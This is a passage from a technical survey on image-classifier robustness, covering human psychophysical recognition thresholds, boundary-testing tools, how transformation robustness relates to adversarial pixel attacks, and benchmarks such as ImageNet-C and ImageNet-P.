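A handwritten 6 becomes a 9 when rotated by 180 degrees. The label-preserving range, meaning the parameter values at which the original label is still correct, ends somewhere before that. A change in prediction from "6" to "9" is therefore an error at 20 degrees but correct at 170, and at 180 degrees it would be an error for the prediction to stay "6". Nobody can give the exact angle where the range ends, because a 6 lying on its side isn't clearly either digit. The range also depends on the image, since a 0 or an 8 is still the same digit after a half-turn. A metamorphic relation such as "rotation keeps the label" therefore needs a limit that suits the images.

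If a photograph of a dog is gradually darkened to black, the correct label arguably never changes, but at some point the pixels can no longer distinguish it from a photograph of a fox. Subtracting 255 from every pixel value erases everything. Multiplying every value by 0.02 leaves six levels, from 0 to 5, which look black on a screen, but a program could multiply them by 50 and recover a crude version of the picture. Whether the information is "still visible" can therefore depend on whether a person or a program is examining the image.

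A dog 200 pixels tall is only 4 pixels tall when scaled to 2% of its size. The label is still correct, but 4 rows of pixels probably don't show enough detail to tell a dog from a fox, though a lead or a kennel in the background might help. The detail disappears gradually as the dog shrinks, so somebody has to measure the size at which recognition fails.

Turning a square photograph of a car by 180 degrees loses no pixels, and people still recognise the car. Whether a changed prediction is an error depends on the model's task. A program that sorts scanned photographs will receive some of them upside down, so a changed prediction is an error. A camera fixed behind a windscreen never takes a picture with the sky at the bottom, so the same change matters much less in a driving system. (An overturned car on an upright road is a different picture, and a driving system does need to recognise it.)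 Spieker and Gotlieb turned test images upside down and the network misclassified half of them, but we can't tell from that count alone how many of those failures would matter in use.

An engineer can determine which image changes matter for the task by writing down where the model will operate. Finding out how much a picture can change and still be readable requires an experiment with people.

### Measuring what people can still recognise

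Psychophysics is the branch of psychology that measures how responses depend on a stimulus the experimenter controls. An eye test is a familiar example, with letters that shrink from row to row until the patient can't read them. To study blur, an experimenter shows people photographs blurred by different amounts, records the share of correct answers at each strength, and fits a smooth curve to the results. This is a psychometric curve. It is usually S-shaped, and a common choice is the logistic function:

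accuracy(φ) = g + d / (1 + e^(k(φ − m)))

Here g is the accuracy of guessing, d is how far above guessing people score on clear pictures, and k sets how steeply accuracy falls. The midpoint m, which experimenters usually report as the threshold, is the strength at which people have lost half of their advantage over guessing.

Suppose viewers choose between "dog" and "fox", φ is the width of the blur in pixels, and the fit gives g = 0.5, d = 0.48, k = 0.5 and m = 12:

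| Blur width | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 pixels | 98% |
| 6 pixels | 96% |
| 12 pixels | 74% |
| 16 pixels | 56% |
| 20 pixels | 51% |

The threshold is 12 pixels, which is a high limit to hold a model to because people already get a quarter of the pictures wrong there. A tester who wants to stay in the range where people lose almost no accuracy would stop at about 6 pixels. Both numbers come from the same curve, so a report of a "human threshold" needs to include the accuracy it corresponds to.

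Showing every strength equally often wastes trials on pictures that are far too easy or far too hard. A staircase avoids this by choosing each picture based on the previous answers. The simplest staircase increases the blur after a correct answer and reduces it after a wrong one. It settles where increases and reductions are equally likely, at 50% correct. With two possible answers, guessing already gives 50%, so experimenters often require two correct answers in a row before increasing the blur. If p is the probability of a correct answer, the staircase then settles where p × p = 1/2, or about 71% correct.

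Leibo, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues (2018), in *Psychlab*, built a staircase into a simulated laboratory for testing people and game-playing AI agents on the same tasks. Each trial comes from the current difficulty level, the next level up, or a random level no harder than the current one. The difficulty rises if the subject gets at least 75% of the next level's trials right, and falls if the subject gets less than 50% of the current level's trials right. Leibo and colleagues point out that a threshold is in the units of the stimulus, so an engineer can easily tell whether an agent can distinguish objects of the required size. They found that UNREAL, a leading agent of the time, had worse visual acuity than people even at the same image resolution.

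### Curves for networks in 2016 and 2020

In *PsyPhy*, RichardWebster, Anthony and Scheirer (2016) applied the method to five image networks, including AlexNet and VGG-19. For each class, they started from the picture that the network scored highest, altered it in up to 200 steps, and plotted accuracy against the strength of the change. Thresholds for ordinary photographs would probably be lower, because the network classifies them by a smaller margin to begin with.

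In one task, the network had to decide which of two pictures matched an altered one. When RichardWebster and colleagues shrank computer-generated objects to 20% of their size, accuracy fell to about 60% or lower, compared with 50% for guessing. The objects' structure was still clearly visible, so these failures count as errors, unlike failures on a dog 4 pixels tall.

They also tested 24 people, but at only one strength per transformation and with five trials each, so they could compare single points but not whole curves. People usually did better than the networks, except with reduced contrast and increased brightness, where they scored about 9% below VGG-19. People did worse in the contrast test even though their task was easier, with three possible answers instead of the networks' 1,000.

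RichardWebster and colleagues summarised each curve in one number, the area under it, and warned that this number depends on the range tested. Suppose a model's accuracy follows a logistic curve from 100% down to 0, with its midpoint at a blur of 10 pixels. Its average accuracy between 0 and 20 pixels is 50%. Extending the test to 40 pixels lowers the average to 25%, because accuracy is near zero over the added range, but the midpoint stays at 10 pixels.

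For this reason, Nicholson (2020), in *Psychophysical Evaluation of Deep Re-Identification Models*, used the fitted midpoint instead. Re-identification means recognising the same pedestrian in pictures from different cameras or times. Nicholson covered, cropped and shifted the pictures by increasing amounts and fitted a logistic curve to the share of correct matches. The midpoint still depends partly on the range tested. If the tester stops before accuracy has fallen far, the fitted midpoint is a guess. A logistic curve also can't describe accuracy that falls and then recovers, as it might for a car turned through a full circle.

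The midpoint can also make a weak model look robust, because it measures the fall from the model's own starting accuracy. Suppose one model matches 90% of untouched pictures and 45% when a fifth of the picture is covered, while another starts at 10% and falls to 5% when a third is covered. The second has the higher midpoint and is nearly useless. Nicholson saw this effect with a general-purpose ResNet-50 that had no training in re-identification, and advised reading the midpoint together with the unaltered accuracy. (The thesis states in one place that a lower midpoint means more robustness, which must be a slip, since a higher midpoint means that the model tolerates a larger change.)

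### Where people and classifiers separate a duck from a rabbit

In the examples so far, the original photograph has a known correct label. *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images* (Hu, DuTell and colleagues, 2026) studies pictures that have none. The researchers made 300 pictures with Stable Diffusion, an image generator that turns a text prompt into a list of numbers and then into a picture. They mixed the numbers for "a duck" and "a rabbit", with the rabbit's share ranging from 30% to 70%. They also varied the guidance scale, which sets how strictly the generator follows the prompt.

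Nineteen people saw each picture for half a second and chose "duck" or "rabbit". Eight ImageNet classifiers processed the same pictures, and the researchers compared their scores for rabbit classes with those for duck classes. They fitted a logistic curve to the share of "rabbit" answers:

P(rabbit) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(α − m)))

where α is the share of rabbit in the mixture and m is the share at which both answers are equally likely. Depending on the guidance scale, m was between 0.47 and 0.49 for people and between 0.36 and 0.46 for the classifiers. The classifiers therefore switched to "rabbit" when the mixture contained less rabbit.

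At a medium guidance scale, m was 0.480 for people and 0.419 for ResNet-50. Given the reported slopes, about a third of people would answer "rabbit" for a mixture with 45% rabbit, while ResNet-50 would give that answer nearly three quarters of the time. Most of the classifiers also switched more sharply than people did.

It would be wrong to count this disagreement as an error by the classifiers. The 50% point of the mixture is a convenient reference rather than the correct answer, because a half-and-half list of numbers may not produce a picture that is half duck. Some of the gap may also come from the labels, since ImageNet's duck classes are "drake" and "red-breasted merganser", and a generated duck might not closely resemble either. In a repeat with elephants and rabbits, people were again closer to the middle than the classifiers, but the classifiers' bias was smaller.

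### Requirements based on human tolerance

Hu and colleagues, whose 2022 visibility scale runs from 0 (no visible loss) to 1 (all visual information lost), turned human limits into requirements that software can check. They work as follows:

1. Choose a task and a transformation. The example task is deciding whether a photograph contains a car.
2. Alter 1,000 photographs by random amounts, and measure each change on the visibility scale.
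3. Show every altered and original photograph to five people for 0.2 seconds each. Nobody sees two versions of the same photograph.
4. Sort the answers by the size of the change, smooth them, and use a statistical test to find where people's accuracy falls significantly below their accuracy on the originals.
5. Require the model to be at least as accurate on altered photographs within that range as on the originals.

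A second requirement needs no correct labels. It uses the range in which people's answers stay the same, and requires the model's answers to stay the same there too. About 2,000 people took part, and the limits for ImageNet photographs were:

| Transformation | People's accuracy holds up to | People's answers hold up to |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 |
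| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Red, green and blue shifts | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |

The large gap for contrast is possible because predictions can change from wrong to right as well as from right to wrong. If equal numbers change each way, accuracy stays the same.

None of the 13 models tested met the requirements with 95% confidence, but the test was almost impossible to pass. To pass, a model's drop in accuracy plus 1.645 standard deviations had to be zero or less. With added noise, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 99.53% to 99.08%, a drop of 0.45 percentage points with a standard deviation of 0.61, which gives a total of 1.45 points. With that standard deviation, a model would have to be a full point more accurate on noisy photographs than on the originals, which would put its accuracy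 above 100%.

For the ImageNet models, the gaps were all below 0.7 points, on an easy two-way task. For models trained on the tiny CIFAR-10 images, the largest drop in accuracy was 8 points, after contrast changes. Some models that a standard benchmark had ranked highly did poorly on the requirement that answers stay unchanged. One ranked second for accuracy on compressed images but last for keeping its answers the same.

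These limits describe a set of photographs, so they can't settle whether a particular flip is an error. People's average accuracy under frost may hold up at 0.8 even when ice completely hides a particular car. The limits also depend on the size of the experiment, because more answers would let the test detect smaller drops in accuracy, which would shorten the range. The visibility scale can't measure rotation or changes of size, so this method can't supply a human limit in degrees.

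*Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) extended the work to 14 transformations, 16 object categories and 7,718 people. It compared curves over the full scale instead of stopping at a limit. No model matched people's accuracy throughout, and the gap was widest for blur. With Gaussian noise, the predictions of three of the 21 models, including the "giant" version of DINOv2, were at least as consistent as people's. These three models were also more accurate than people once the noise passed about 0.85.

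### Searching for pairs on either side of a boundary

Another approach is to find a model's boundary first and then ask people what they see there. Riccio and Tonella (2020), in *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing*, built a tool for this called DeepJanus. It looks for pairs of similar inputs, one that the model handles correctly and one that it doesn't. For handwritten digits, it works like this:

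1. Take a digit that the model labels correctly, and convert it from pixels into curves with movable control points.
2. Make two copies, and move a control point in one of them.
3. Convert both back into pixels, run the model, and calculate the margin of the correct label for each. If one margin is positive and the other negative, the pair lies on either side of the boundary.
4. Keep pairs whose members are close to each other but unlike the pairs already found.
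5. Move more control points and repeat, for thousands of rounds.

Moving control points changes the handwriting instead of adding specks, so the results still look like pen strokes. There is no single transformation parameter, but the same question arises of whether the original label is still correct after the change.

Riccio and Tonella compared two versions of a digit network. The good version labelled 99.1% of test digits correctly, and the poor one, trained with an unsuitable setting, labelled 84.3% correctly. They showed people 90 misclassified digits from each network's boundary. People recognised 82 from the poor network's boundary and 69 from the good network's. Their average confidence about the digits they recognised, on a scale from −2 to 2, was 1.52 for the poor network and 0.46 for the good one.

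The contrast was stronger for a simulated car that had to keep its lane. Riccio and Tonella checked the roads against American design guidelines, which set a minimum curve radius of 47 feet at 15 miles per hour. Of the 142 roads on which the well-trained car left its lane, only one met the guideline, compared with 56 of 229 for the poorly trained car.

A good model's boundary therefore tends to lie where people also find the task hard, or outside what the task covers. A distant boundary can be a sign of quality, and a flip there may not be an error. But people still recognised 69 of the good network's 90 boundary digits, which suggests that most of those flips were errors, though only one person viewed each digit. A boundary can also be too distant. A classifier that outputs "6" for every image never flips, even when the 6 has become a 9.

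Pixel distance barely distinguishes the two digit networks. The average distance of the misclassified digits from a plain printed digit was 10.60 for the good network and 10.33 for the poor one. But when pairs of people compared a digit from each network's boundary, both people found the poor network's digit easier to read in 77 of 100 comparisons, and the good network's in 4.

*Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2025) introduced Mimicry, a tool that aims for a particular wrong label, unlike DeepJanus. Mimicry generates a picture of, say, a 5 and checks which class the classifier scores second highest. If that is 6, it generates a 6 and blends features of the two pictures, such as shape and texture, in different proportions until it finds a blend that the classifier scores equally as 5 and 6, or the search ends. If another class moves into second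 place during the search, Mimicry can target that class instead.

Mimicry gets closer to an even split than DeepJanus does, but its pictures are often ambiguous to people as well. Human raters could select every class they recognised in a picture:

| Tool and images | Original class recognised | Target class recognised | Some valid class recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepJanus, handwritten digits | 69% | 9% | 83% |
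| Mimicry, handwritten digits | 46% | 42% | 97% |
| Mimicry, ten ImageNet classes | 19% | 6% | 71% |

People were divided almost as evenly as the classifier on Mimicry's digits, so a flip on one of them is usually a reasonable response to an ambiguous picture. On ImageNet, people rarely recognised either intended class. Weißl and colleagues suggest that optimising for the classifier's boundary may make complex pictures harder for people to interpret. These pictures locate the classifier's boundary well, but they are evidence of an error only when people still recognise the original class.

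### Whether people are the right standard

There are good reasons to object to using human vision as the reference, as all of these methods do. Machines can recognise some pictures that people can't, such as the photograph with only six dark levels, or the very noisy images on which DINOv2 did better than people. A model that fails on such a picture may be worse than it needs to be, even though no person could have done better. The human limits also come from people who saw each picture for a fraction of a second and might have recognised more with longer to look. Hu and colleagues concede an opposite objection, that human performance may seem too hard for a model to match.

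Human limits can serve as a minimum standard for a vision model, even if its vision works nothing like ours. If people can still name the object, the picture contains enough information to name it, so a model that changes from the right answer to a wrong one has made an avoidable mistake. When people can no longer name the object, another model can serve as the reference. If DINOv2 recognises a dog through noise too heavy for people, the information is still there, and a second model that changes from the right answer to a wrong one on that picture has also made an avoidable mistake.

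Some evidence suggests that the minimum is attainable. Shen and colleagues gave a standard ResNet-50 a little extra training on about 12,000 images altered over the full visibility scale. For glass blur, which distorts a picture like frosted glass, the model's accuracy curve covered 57% of the area under the human curve before the extra training and 77% after it.

How far a model should go beyond the minimum depends on its use. A driving system that replaces a human driver should at least recognise what the driver would have recognised, and roads and signs are designed for human eyes. A system that searches night-time footage for missing people is useful because it might find what a person would miss, so a flip in a picture that looks black to us could still be a serious failure. When no viewer or program can recover the content, a classifier that has to choose one of 1,000 labels can only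 guess, but a model that generates text could describe the picture as unreadable.

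## How transformation thresholds relate to adversarial robustness

An adversarial example is an image altered slightly, often invisibly, to make a model mislabel it. Adversarial robustness researchers usually let the attacker change every pixel independently, as long as no change is large. Measuring a flip threshold also means finding the smallest change that flips the prediction, but only within one type of transformation, such as rotation or brightening. A simple but fairly weak inequality relates the two measurements.

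### Changing every pixel, or moving along a curve

The minimum adversarial distance of an image x is the size of the smallest pixel change that flips its prediction:

d(x) = inf { ‖δ‖ : h(x + δ) ≠ h(x) }

Here δ lists the change to each pixel value, and the bars stand for a norm such as ℓ∞ or ℓ2. For Inception-v3, δ has 268,203 entries, and the attacker can set each one separately. Rotation varies only the angle, so it can only move the image along a single curve in pixel space.

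An attacker with full control of the pixels could produce any picture on that curve. If a rotation by φ flips the prediction, the difference between the rotated picture and the original is therefore one of the changes δ in the definition, and it can't be smaller than the smallest of them:

‖T(x; φ) − x‖ ≥ d(x), for every φ that flips the prediction

If the picture changes smoothly with the angle, the inequality also holds at φ* itself.

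A threshold search therefore gives an upper bound on the minimum adversarial distance. Suppose the dog photograph flips at 14 degrees, and the largest pixel difference between the rotated picture and the original is 230 levels. Then some change of at most 230 levels per pixel flips the prediction, but an attacker who chooses every pixel might need only two levels. If the prediction never flips during the rotation, the search gives no bound. Neither result guarantees that the prediction will stay the same under small pixel changes.

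### A classifier with four pixels

We can work out both quantities by hand for a linear classifier with four pixels, whose values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Its margin is

margin = 3p₁ − 2p₂ + 2p₃ − 2p₄

For a pale grey image with all four pixels at 0.9, the margin is 0.9 × (3 − 2 + 2 − 2) = 0.9.

An attacker who may change each pixel by up to ε reduces the margin most by lowering the pixels with positive weights and raising the ones with negative weights, each by the full ε. The margin then falls by 3ε + 2ε + 2ε + 2ε = 9ε and reaches zero at ε = 0.1, when the pixels are 0.8, 1.0, 0.8 and 1.0. No smaller ℓ∞ change can bring the margin to zero, because 9ε is the largest reduction possible for a given ε.

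Darkening subtracts the same amount t from every pixel. The positive and negative weights almost cancel, so the margin falls by only (3 − 2 + 2 − 2)t = t. It reaches zero at t = 0.9, when the picture is completely black. This is nine times the smallest free change that reaches the boundary. Brightening never reaches the boundary, because it raises the margin.

The gap tends to grow with the number of pixels. Suppose a linear model has n weights of equal size w and random signs. Changing every pixel by ε, with the sign chosen separately for each, can move the margin by n × w × ε. Darkening every pixel by t typically moves it by only about √n × w × t, because most of the weights cancel. The darkening has to be roughly √n times as large to have the same effect, or about 500 times for the 268,203 inputs of Inception-v3. This is only a rough picture, since real networks aren't linear and their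 weights aren't random, but it helps explain how an invisible pixel change can flip a prediction that a large change in brightness doesn't.

### What a pixel guarantee covers

The inequality is more useful in the other direction. A proof that no pixel change below a certain size flips a photograph's prediction also covers every transformation that changes the pixels by less than that amount.

A common limit on adversarial perturbations is 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, so no pixel value may change by more than 8 of the 255 levels. A guarantee for this limit covers brightness shifts of up to 8 levels in either direction, since clipping can only make the changes smaller. It also covers contrast changes of up to about 3%, because multiplying a pixel value p by 1 + φ changes it by φ × p, which is at most 8 levels if φ is no more than 8/255. For a dark photograph whose brightest pixel is 100, the guarantee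 extends to 8%.

A guarantee against pixel changes of up to 8 levels covers almost no rotation. Suppose a photograph has a sharp horizontal edge between black and white, 140 columns from its centre. Rotating the photograph by about 0.013 degrees moves that edge by 0.03 pixels, which with bilinear interpolation changes the pixels beside it by 8 levels. With nearest-pixel interpolation, a pixel at the edge jumps from black to white at about 0.2 degrees, a change of 255 levels. If the edge is soft, brightening by 10 levels per pixel, the guarantee lasts until about a third of a degree. The prediction may well survive much larger rotations, but a pixel guarantee can't establish that.

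### Rotations and shifts in 2017

Models can be robust to changes that no guarantee covers, so training a network to withstand pixel attacks could still help it with rotations in practice. Engstrom and colleagues tested this in their 2017 paper, which appeared at a conference in 2019. Besides the rotations described earlier, they shifted the images by up to about 10% of their width, or 3 pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 24 for ImageNet.

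They compared four ways of choosing a rotation of up to 30 degrees together with a shift:

- **Random:** apply one randomly chosen combination.
- **Gradient:** start from a random combination and take 200 steps in the direction that increases the network's error fastest.
- **Worst of 10:** try ten random combinations and keep the most harmful.
- **Grid:** try all 775 combinations of 31 angles, 5 horizontal shifts and 5 vertical shifts.

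The table gives the accuracy of the standard networks.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| Random | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Gradient | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Worst of 10 | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Grid | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

The gradient attack did no better than a single random draw on CIFAR-10, and hardly any better on ImageNet. In pixel attacks, by contrast, gradient methods reliably find near-worst-case changes. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the network's error against angle and shift and found many local maxima, where gradient ascent gets stuck. They suggested that having so few parameters makes this worse. They also questioned how close ManiFool, the gradient search for geometric changes described earlier, comes to the true minimum.

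As with rotation alone, adding a black border to keep the whole picture in view didn't remove the failures. With bordered images, the networks scored 15.4% on ImageNet and 6.6% on CIFAR-10 under the full grid attack. Accuracy under this attack also fell when the filling differed from the one used in training. A CIFAR-10 network trained on transformed images with black filling scored 59.9% under a grid attack with the same filling and 40.6% with mirrored edges. Training on a random mix of the two fillings raised the score for mirrored edges to 52.6% and lowered the score for black filling by only about 3 points.

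Engstrom and colleagues tested whether pixel robustness carries over to image transformations by running the same attacks on adversarially trained networks. Adversarial training perturbs each training image, here within an ℓ∞ limit, and teaches the network to label the perturbed version correctly. The last three columns give accuracy under grid attacks.

| Network | No attack | Shifts | Rotations | Both |
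|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 99.3% | 89.8% | 71.0% | 26.0% |
| MNIST, pixel-trained | 98.7% | 34.1% | 72.0% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 92.6% | 66.2% | 24.7% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10, pixel-trained | 80.2% | 59.0% | 21.0% | 6.0% |

Engstrom and colleagues conclude that robustness to pixel changes and robustness to rotations and shifts are largely orthogonal, meaning that having one reveals little about the other. On MNIST, however, training against pixel changes did harm and lowered the network's accuracy under shifts by more than 50 points. When they attacked networks with pixel changes on top of rotations and shifts, the total loss in accuracy was roughly the sum of the separate losses.

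Training on the transformations themselves helped much more. Random rotations and shifts during training raised accuracy under the full grid attack to 95.8% on MNIST and 58.9% on CIFAR-10, but only to 32.9% on ImageNet. Training on the worst of ten random transformations raised the ImageNet figure to 52.8%, but took about six times as long as standard training. The best ImageNet result, 56%, came from also having the network label several slightly transformed copies of each picture and using the most frequent label.

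### Moving the camera and the lights

Rotating a photograph only crudely imitates moving the camera, which also reveals new sides of an object and changes its perspective. In *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021) used computer graphics to search over these changes directly.

They rendered about half a million images of 3D objects in 11 categories. Ten numbers describe the camera: three for its position, three for the point it faces, three for which way is up and one for the width of its view. Another 11 numbers describe each of the one to four lights. They drew all these numbers at random from known ranges and trained several networks on the images. Since the search stays inside the same ranges, every image it finds could have come up in training.

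Their tool, CMA-Search, uses no gradients and starts from an image that the network labels correctly. It renders a batch of scenes with slightly different settings, then concentrates the next batch around the most harmful ones. It repeats this process, stopping early if the network makes a mistake. Madan and colleagues note that, on simple artificial data, an earlier gradient method found such errors only when each input had more than 60 numbers. This fits with the failure of gradients on rotations and shifts.

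The size of each change in the table is the distance between the old and new settings, as a percentage of the permitted range.

| Network | Camera: error found | Average change | Lights: error found | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 71% | 1.8% | 42% | 6.5% |
| Anti-aliased network | 45% | 2.3% | 40% | 7.0% |
| Truly shift-invariant network | 53% | 2.2% | 25% | 6.7% |
| ViT | 85% | 1.3% | 65% | 4.6% |

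The designs of the anti-aliased and shift-invariant networks make them less sensitive to sideways shifts. These networks resisted camera movements better than ResNet18, but the search still found nearby errors for about half of the images they labelled correctly.

These averages count only successful searches, so they have the same bias as an average flip threshold that leaves out images whose prediction never flips. They are also upper bounds, because the search may have missed a smaller harmful movement. ResNet18 labelled only 75% of new renderings correctly and ViT only 58%, so many of the starting images probably had small margins. Madan and colleagues also found failures for CLIP, using software that generates new views of ImageNet photographs, but they give only examples, not a failure rate.

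The networks' errors were spread across all camera positions with no obvious pattern, whereas people find objects harder to recognise upside down or from unusual angles. An engineer therefore couldn't avoid the errors by ruling out a few awkward viewpoints.

### Does the separation hold in newer models?

Engstrom and colleagues' result holds in part. Studies from 2025 confirm that testing pixel robustness is a poor substitute for testing robustness to other changes, but they also include several cases where one kind of robustness helps with another. These studies use corruptions, warps and shifts more than plain rotations, so they are only indirect evidence about the original result.

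*Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison, covering 326 ImageNet models. Each model's score is its accuracy on attacked or corrupted images divided by its accuracy on the originals, so a score of 1 means no loss. Across all the models, scores for pixel attacks had no statistically significant correlation with scores for corruptions such as blur, fog and compression. In 11 matched pairs of models, adversarial training raised the average score for pixel attacks from 0.12 to 0.52, while the score for corruptions went from 0.66 to 0.62, a difference that could be chance. Transformers trained on a larger set of images scored higher on corruptions (0.75 instead of 0.69) but lower on pixel attacks (0.17 instead of 0.21).

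Warps are closer to rotations because they move pixels instead of recolouring them. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) tested CIFAR-10 networks on StAdv, an attack that bends an image slightly and smoothly. It also tested a training penalty for altered images that moved the class scores far from their original values. These images came from either the ℓ∞ attack or random noise.

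| Training against ℓ∞ attacks | No attack | ℓ∞ attack | Warp |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 85.5% | 51.0% | 6.3% |
| Penalty on attacked images | 83.2% | 51.5% | 19.5% |
| Penalty on noisy images | 78.0% | 40.6% | 42.3% |

The first row repeats the 2017 pattern, since a network that withstood half of the pixel attacks failed on almost every warp. But the other rows show that the gap isn't fixed. Although none of these networks was trained on warps, the penalty on noisy images raised their accuracy on warps by 36 points. The gains on warps came with lower accuracy on untouched images and, with the noise penalty, on pixel attacks. Dai and colleagues prove that the difference in a network's average error under two attacks is limited by how far each attack moves its scores, so the two errors must be similar if the scores barely move under either attack.

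Training a network to withstand other image changes can make it less robust to pixel attacks. When Dai and colleagues gave a network trained against ℓ2 attacks extra training on warps alone, its accuracy on warps rose from 2.1% to 54.5%, but its accuracy under ℓ2 attacks fell from 69.7% to 45.5%. In *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested 21 attacks on CIFAR-10, none of them a plain rotation. They found that training against pixel attacks improved robustness to most of the others, such as fog, blur and snow, but training against most of those tended to weaken robustness to pixel attacks.

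The clearest evidence that transformation robustness and adversarial robustness are not fully separate comes from network design. In *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness*, Wang, Uddin and colleagues (2025) built small networks whose internal responses turn or rescale along with the picture. These networks withstood pixel attacks better than ordinary ones without any adversarial training. A ten-layer version built entirely from such layers kept 65.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a multi-step gradient attack with a limit of 0.01, or about 2.5 levels. However, the rotation layers are built around quarter-turns, so they guarantee nothing about a 10-degree tilt. On corrupted images attacked at the same limit, a network with a rotation branch scored 13.6% on average, compared with 7.3% for the ordinary network. Adding a scale branch lowered the score to 3.0%, although that combination had been the strongest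 on uncorrupted images.

A model can be robust to some transformations of one kind but not to others of the same kind. *Alias-Free ViT* reports a grid attack on image transformers that uses 169 shifts of up to 6 pixels in each direction, with pixels pushed off one side reappearing on the other. The smallest ordinary transformer lost 25% of its accuracy and a larger one lost 14%, while the paper's redesigned models lost 2% and less than 1%. A rival design kept its full accuracy under whole-pixel shifts, as its construction guarantees, but lost some under half-pixel shifts.

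### Accuracy at a limit and the distribution of smallest changes

Most of these studies report the share of images that a model still labels correctly after the worst change an attacker can make within a fixed limit. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports this share for ImageNet classifiers, with an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255. One of them, a Swin-B transformer, correctly labelled 79.1% of unaltered images, 55.6% after a gradient attack called PGD, and 53.1% after AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks.

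The alternative is to find the smallest harmful change for each image and report all of these distances. Accuracy at any limit then follows by counting:

accuracy at limit ε = share of images with a distance greater than ε

An image that the model mislabels from the start gets a distance of 0. (The distances here refer to the correct label, so a flip from a wrong answer to a right one doesn't count.) Take six invented images with distances of 0, 1, 3, 5, 6 and 12 pixel levels:

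| Limit | Images still correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 levels | 1, 3, 5, 6, 12 | 5/6 |
| 2 levels | 3, 5, 6, 12 | 4/6 |
| 4 levels | 5, 6, 12 | 3/6 |
| 8 levels | 12 | 1/6 |

Accuracy at a single limit doesn't determine the individual distances. An accuracy of 3/6 at a limit of 4 levels also fits distances of 0, 2, 4, 5, 5 and 5, and a model with those distances would get every image wrong at a limit of 8.

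The same counting works for flip thresholds. If F(10) is the share of images whose prediction flips at some rotation of up to 10 degrees, then 1 − F(10) is the share that no such rotation flips. With rotation, a prediction can recover at a larger angle after its first flip. Pixel attacks have no counterpart to this, because an attacker allowed to change pixels by up to 8 levels can also change them by only 3.

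If a search overestimates the distances, every accuracy calculated from them is either right or too high. A fixed-limit test has the same weakness. Swin-B, for example, seemed 2.5 points more accurate until a stronger attack found more errors. But a fixed-limit test takes less computation, because the tester can stop working on an image as soon as an attack finds any change within the limit that causes an error, without searching for the smallest.

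### Severity levels and flip rates

ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P, two well-known test sets by Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich, measure neither the worst case within a limit nor the smallest change that flips a prediction.

ImageNet-C contains altered copies of the ImageNet validation photographs. According to *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), it has 19 kinds of noise, blur, weather and digital damage, each at five levels of severity. A model's error rate at level 3 includes only the photographs it gets wrong at that level. The model may get a photograph wrong at level 2 and right at level 3, so the error rate is closer to a violation rate than to the share of photographs whose predictions have flipped by that level. Like TestifAI's levels, these locate a flip only to within one level and don't put fog and compression on a common scale.

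*CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) brought this kind of test closer to a threshold search. It used an image generator to add snow, fog, a cartoon style or one of 11 other changes to a picture in gradually increasing amounts. Each picture's failure point is the smallest amount at which the classifier gets the label wrong. With snow, failures accumulated gradually, while with the cartoon style most occurred at about 1.5 on the benchmark's scale. One possible reason is that ImageNet has a "comic book" class, which a cartoon of any object might resemble.

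The ranking of models also changed with the amount of transformation. With a painting style, a standard vision transformer did better than the other models when the change was small and worse when it was large. Dünkel and colleagues describe their plots of failure points as counts of the images misclassified at each amount. These counts match the number of first failures only if each image is counted once, so readers need to know how the study treated images that fail, recover and fail again.

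ImageNet-P consists of short sequences in which a photograph changes a little from one frame to the next, for example by rotating or getting brighter. For most of the changes, the test counts how often the label differs between neighbouring frames. Dividing that share by the share for AlexNet, an older network, gives the flip rate. Three invented sequences of five frames show how the count differs from a threshold:

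| Labels in order | First changed frame | Changes between neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| dog, dog, dog, dog, fox | 5 | 1 of 4 |
| dog, fox, fox, fox, fox | 2 | 1 of 4 |
| dog, fox, dog, fox, dog | 2 | 4 of 4 |

The first two sequences have the same number of flips, although one prediction lasts much longer. The last two have the same threshold, but only one keeps switching labels. A low flip rate is useful for video, where repeated label changes are a nuisance, but it doesn't measure how much change a model can withstand.

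### Reaching a boundary with labels alone

Many attacks on pixels need the gradient, which requires access to the network's weights. Someone who uses a model through a website may see nothing but the label. For rotations and shifts this is hardly an obstacle, since the worst-of-10 attack needs only ten answers from the model. Pixel changes are harder, because there are far too many to try at random, and attacks that see only labels usually rely on bisection. HopSkipJump, which Chen, Jordan and Wainwright published in 2019, is a well-known example. In outline, it works like this:

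1. Start with any picture that the model labels differently from the original.
2. Blend the two pictures, and bisect on the proportions until the blend lies almost exactly on the boundary.
3. Make many tiny random changes to the blend and note which ones put it on the flipped side. Their average shows roughly which way the boundary faces.
4. Move the blend a short way in that direction, then bisect back towards the original.
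5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, getting closer to the original each time.

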